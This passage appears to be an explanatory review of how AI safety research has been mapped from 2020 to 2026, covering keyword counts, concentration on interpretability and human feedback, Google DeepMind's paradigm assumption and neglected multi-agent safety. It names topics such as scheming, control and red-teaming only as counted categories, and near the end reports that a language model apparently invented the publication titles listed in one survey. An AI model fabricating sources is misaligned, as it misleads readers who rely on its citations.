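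The choice of categories can leave out a whole area. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of about 20 journals that used only the most frequent keywords, which included vague ones such as "design" and "prediction" but none for planning, an important part of AI. Artefacts can be harder to classify than techniques because it is not always clear where a system ends. The *Facets* study describes a hypothetical robot that finds its way through a building with help from programs on the internet, sensors in the walls and the devices of the people inside. Readers might disagree about whether to classify this as a robot or an online service.

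The study's coverage is also incomplete. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to leave other major venues out of the conference part, including two leading machine learning conferences, because their source lacked keywords for them. AI Topics covers more kinds of document, but it contains only what its software finds. Safety work that companies don't publish won't appear in any archive.

Finally, small numbers make neglected combinations hard to identify. Suppose that 2% of the same 500 invented safety documents concern evolutionary methods and 10% concern interruptibility. If the two subjects were unrelated, the expected number of documents about both would be 500 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1. The probability of finding none would be about 37%, so an empty cell in such a table could easily be due to chance. A map that also distinguishes artefacts has many more cells and needs far more documents.

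Reading the documents can resolve some of these doubts. A researcher could take a random sample of 100 documents on evolutionary methods and look for discussions of possible harm under any name. If five contained one, rather than the single document expected from the tags, the apparent deficit would probably be due to vocabulary. The rate would then equal the 5% that the tags give for AI as a whole, though that figure might also rise if someone read the other documents as carefully. The 2020 paper's recommendation that researchers name their artefacts and techniques would also make new work easier to classify. It would not help with older documents or show how much research a technique deserves. Later counts have the same uncertainty. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) has only two papers in its category for safer alternatives to deep learning, which could mean that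 companies overlook these alternatives or that they consider them unpromising.

### Properties and kinds of system

The 2020 paper sorts AI systems by artefact and technique, using document data, while the 2019 survey sorts them by their properties, using literature and reasoning.

Each approach can find things that the other misses. A count of documents would reveal the gap in oracle research described in the survey only if someone had already thought of the category. Document data could in principle test the survey's claim about turn-taking in reinforcement learning research, but probably not through tags, because researchers who take turn-taking for granted have little reason to mention it. Someone would have to read the papers to see how their agents and environments interact.

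Properties are more useful than artefact names for judging whether a result will carry over from one system to another. A delivery drone and a driverless car are different artefacts, but both are heavy, move among people and can be dangerous when they stop. A method that deals with these properties in one may well help with the other. Artefact names are much easier to find in an archive, though.

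Properties may also stay relevant for longer. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called techniques, tasks and applications volatile, and concluded that any list of them would be incomplete. They expected a description based on abilities, such as perception, learning and planning, to survive change much better. The properties in the 2019 survey have a similar advantage, because one can ask about the persistence of a system that nobody has built yet. A map based on the artefacts and techniques of 2020 needs new categories whenever developers create a new kind of system.

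## Later maps of safety research and the paper's diagnosis, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have mapped the safety literature several times since 2020. Most sorted papers by issue or research approach, so their maps show the topics being studied more clearly than the techniques and artefacts.

### Concentration by technique, topic and stage

The closest thing to a count by technique appeared shortly before the conference, in *AI safety* (2020). Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven subjects, including explainability, value alignment and interruptibility. Explainability accounted for most of the growth, while interruptibility and reward hacking stayed small. Among techniques that occurred as keywords, deep learning had 1,910 mentions, decision trees 1,017, fuzzy systems (which reason with degrees of truth) 929 and genetic algorithms (an evolutionary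 method) 738. Reinforcement learning was not among the eleven most frequent entries.

This looks like a far more varied field than the one that worried Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but the breadth of the search probably explains most of the difference. The journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and an article on a noise-resistant classifier could count as safety research even if its authors had never considered how to shut down an AI system. Juric and colleagues did not break down the keywords by subject, so their figures don't show which techniques the papers on interruptibility used.

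In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) collected 2,783 mainly peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, kept 383 and sorted them by type of risk and kind of method. The largest of their eight risk types was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data. They didn't set out to count techniques, but techniques appeared when a program grouped words that tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. Two of the four groups were reinforcement learning and supervised learning, the two that Amodei and colleagues had discussed in 2016. The others were adversarial attacks and the human and social side of safety.

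The search may have contributed to this result. Its terms included supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, but not evolutionary methods or planning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose lessons applied to only one field of use. This is sensible in a review of general methods, but it removes much of the work on particular artefacts. For example, it would exclude a paper on landing delivery drones safely unless its lessons applied to other systems.

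Concentration by topic is much easier to show. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grouped publications on robustness, interpretability and reward learning by their citations. The analysts chose these areas beforehand, so the brief can't show what lies outside them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covered more approaches but only 80 papers, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two dealt with safety by design and none with multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. The researchers expected commercial incentives to do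 little to encourage work on either subject.

A much larger count from November 2026 had a similar result. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its main purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named one. The classification also divided the safety papers into 19 subdomains. 72% of the safety papers were on interpretability (761 papers), alignment training (398) or red-teaming (422), which means attacking a model to find its flaws. Multi-agent safety had 19 papers.

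The small counts are only approximate. Each paper could have only one main subdomain, so a study of attacks on a group of agents might count as red-teaming. Language models also misclassify some papers. Where two models disagreed, a human reader agreed with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. But correcting errors of this size is very unlikely to raise the count of 19 papers enough to make this a major research area.

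Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a different imbalance. They sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers into eight subjects, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on pre-release alignment and testing. In a keyword search, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or false statements by models.

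Strauss and colleagues selected most of the papers using terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", so their study covers one family of techniques and can't show whether safety researchers neglect the others. It is more informative about artefacts. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a search engine may all use the same model, but each adds different instructions, data sources and safeguards, which a laboratory test of the model alone may miss. A firm that builds a product on another developer's model may have to add the safeguards itself. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how well firms do this.

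The maps support the 2020 finding of concentration, although the favoured technique has changed. Gauthier's 2018 complaint was about reward-driven agents, while Silva describes a shift over the following years towards attacking and constraining language models. It is harder to judge whether this focus is out of proportion, because AI research as a whole also shifted. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) groups AI papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic and describes a move from model scale and basic perception towards safety, agents and systems that combine several kinds of data. If safety researchers had ignored this change, their field would have been more varied but perhaps less useful.

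### Two meanings of "anticipatory"

The finding about anticipation appears to conflict with a map from March 2026. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and concluded that safety research had "primarily embodied an anticipatory approach". The ethics papers came from two conferences. The safety papers were the 383 from their earlier review and 1,397 others, mostly from the websites of laboratories and research groups. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies. The map thus classifies papers by issue, though some issues, such as unsafe exploration, belong mainly to one technique.

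They used "anticipatory" to contrast safety with ethics. In their account, ethics has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety research tries to reduce risks from AI capabilities. Research is anticipatory in this sense if the harm it addresses lies in the future. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues asked instead whether safety research would be ready for future kinds of system. The invented examples below show that a project can be anticipatory in one sense but not the other.

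| | Harm that people already know | Harm that has not yet happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existing kind of system | Checking a hiring program for discrimination | Testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a new weapon |
| Kind of system not yet in use | Working out how a home assistant could leak private conversations, before any are on sale | Working out how thousands of autonomous agents might collude, before anyone runs so many |

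Testing whether chatbots will help users with weapons is anticipatory work by the standard of 2026, but it is not preparation for a new kind of system. If most safety research is like this, both conclusions can be true.

There is good reason to expect a lot of such research. In *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, Krakovna described the approach as work on problems that researchers expect in advanced AI and can investigate in current systems. Researchers who take this approach will look for new harms in familiar kinds of system, because they can't yet study a problem that only appears in an unfamiliar kind.

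Even when "anticipatory" refers to future harm, it fits some of the literature better than the rest. In their 2025 review, the same two researchers emphasised how much safety work addresses "immediate and practical concerns with current AI systems". The 383 papers in that review make up only about a fifth of the safety papers in the 2026 comparison, so the larger share from laboratories may have changed the overall findings. The most common group of risks in 2026 was still system misspecification, which includes everyday problems such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks.

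Silva found even fewer conference papers on remote dangers. A total of 28 papers, or 1.3% of those counted, dealt with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do). Laboratories may publish more on these subjects outside conferences. Still, "anticipatory" seems to describe the difference between safety and ethics better than it describes a typical safety paper.

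### Google DeepMind's case for the current paradigm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They wanted to prepare for severe harm before there was clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause it. But they deliberately focused on the current way of building AI, assuming that developers would keep using it for the most advanced systems for the foreseeable future. They called this assumption "current paradigm continuation". Krakovna, who had rated such assumptions with Leike in 2018, was a core contributor.

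They define the current paradigm as one that relies on learning and search to turn growing amounts of computation and data into capabilities, and on algorithms that make this process more efficient. They also include the tools and agents that developers build around language models.

The assumption would be false if progress stopped before AI could cause severe harm, or if another paradigm took over. Shah and colleagues argue that progress is unlikely to stop because computation, data and better algorithms drove it in the past, all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until about 2030, and this growth will continue to improve AI. They argue that another paradigm is unlikely to take over because the current one has a head start in expertise and investment, its continued success reduces the incentive to fund alternatives, and no mature alternative shows similar promise.

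They also make a practical argument. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want safety measures that developers can apply to existing training methods at short notice. A plan for systems that nobody knows how to build would not help in that case, and planning without any idea of how AI will be built would be infeasible.

The argument against a takeover is the weaker part of this defence. Shah and colleagues rely on money and expertise staying where they are, as did the participant in the 2018 discussion who expected the best-funded route to win. The lack of mature rivals is also limited evidence, because a new technology is usually immature until shortly before it displaces the old one. Deep learning would have looked unconvincing by this test not long before 2012. If investors avoid alternatives because they expect the current paradigm to last, that expectation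 is partly why there are no mature alternatives.

A mistake about whether another paradigm will take over would also be more serious than a mistake about whether progress will stall. If progress stalled, much of the plan would lose its relevance, but so would the danger. If another paradigm took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and the researchers say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They might have little time to do so. They think AI may soon speed up AI research, which could also lead to a new paradigm sooner.

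Another problem is that the assumption they defend is broader than the plan that depends on it. Large-scale learning and search could include evolutionary methods, while the plan concentrates on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that learn by gradient descent. If developers switched to evolving their systems, the current paradigm might continue by this definition, but parts of the plan might no longer apply. A company that trains foundation models still has good reason to start with them, but that doesn't mean the whole field should, since other researchers can cover the cases the company leaves out.

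Shah and colleagues name the paradigm and describe what happens if they are wrong. They are similarly specific about smaller parts of the plan. Their measures against misuse assume that dangerous capabilities arise in models from a few central developers. If such capabilities came from combining components that are easy to copy, a criminal could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards. Shah and colleagues also note that restricting access to tools is important for agents but much less so for chatbots. The 2020 paper had recommended providing this kind of information about techniques and artefacts, but they had their own practical reasons for doing so, so this is not evidence that they were following the paper's advice.

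*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, does something similar in much less space. For steering, which changes a language model's internal representations while it runs, the review lists several assumptions, including that language models "might scale to AGI", so readers can see what would make the work irrelevant. The details are worth checking, because one person whose group appears in the review complained in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the titles listed for the group's work were invented, apparently by a language model.

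### Language-model assistants and agents as a test

It is easier now than in 2020 to judge how well safety research anticipated new systems, because a new type of AI system has since come into wide use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, followed by agents that use tools and work through tasks in several steps. According to *AI in 2025* (2025), a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, a coding agent called Devin solved about 14% of the tasks in a software benchmark in March 2024, and by November 2025 two newer models had reached 74%. In the speaker's experience, whole teams were using coding agents, including staff without technical training. Companies have also brought agents into homes, as Amazon did with Alexa+.

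Some older safety research proved useful for these systems. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. People compare a system's outputs, and their preferences supply the reward. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that the technique also makes models more likely to respond helpfully. Human feedback was still the three companies' largest safety research subject between 2022 and 2024, although Gauthier had suspected that the problem of specifying rewards would disappear.

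The assumption of discrete actions also held up better than Krakovna and Leike expected, at least for language models, which write by choosing one piece of text after another from a fixed list. The successes came from work on the general problem of how to convey what people want, and did not require anyone to foresee chatbots.

The timing of publications suggests less foresight. Silva counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The steepest rise came after assistants had reached the public, as we would expect if researchers were reacting to them. However, Silva's definition of safety covers only highly capable systems and puts the reliability of narrower ones in a separate class. Few systems in 2020 would have been capable enough to qualify, so part of the rise comes from the definition.

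Research on interacting agents more strongly supports the charge that safety research anticipates problems poorly. The three companies lacked papers on multi-agent safety shortly before agents became useful for programming. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan leaves out harms that arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, on the grounds that each harm tends to need its own remedy and a developer alone can do little about them.

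Some earlier work could still be relevant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers on cooperation or conflict between several agents in both of their reviews, some of them about reinforcement learning. Whether those results hold for language-model agents that read email and spend money depends on both the technique and the artefact, and none of these maps classifies papers by both. A paper about two agents sharing a grid and one about two shopping assistants negotiating a price could therefore both be listed under "multi-agent safety".
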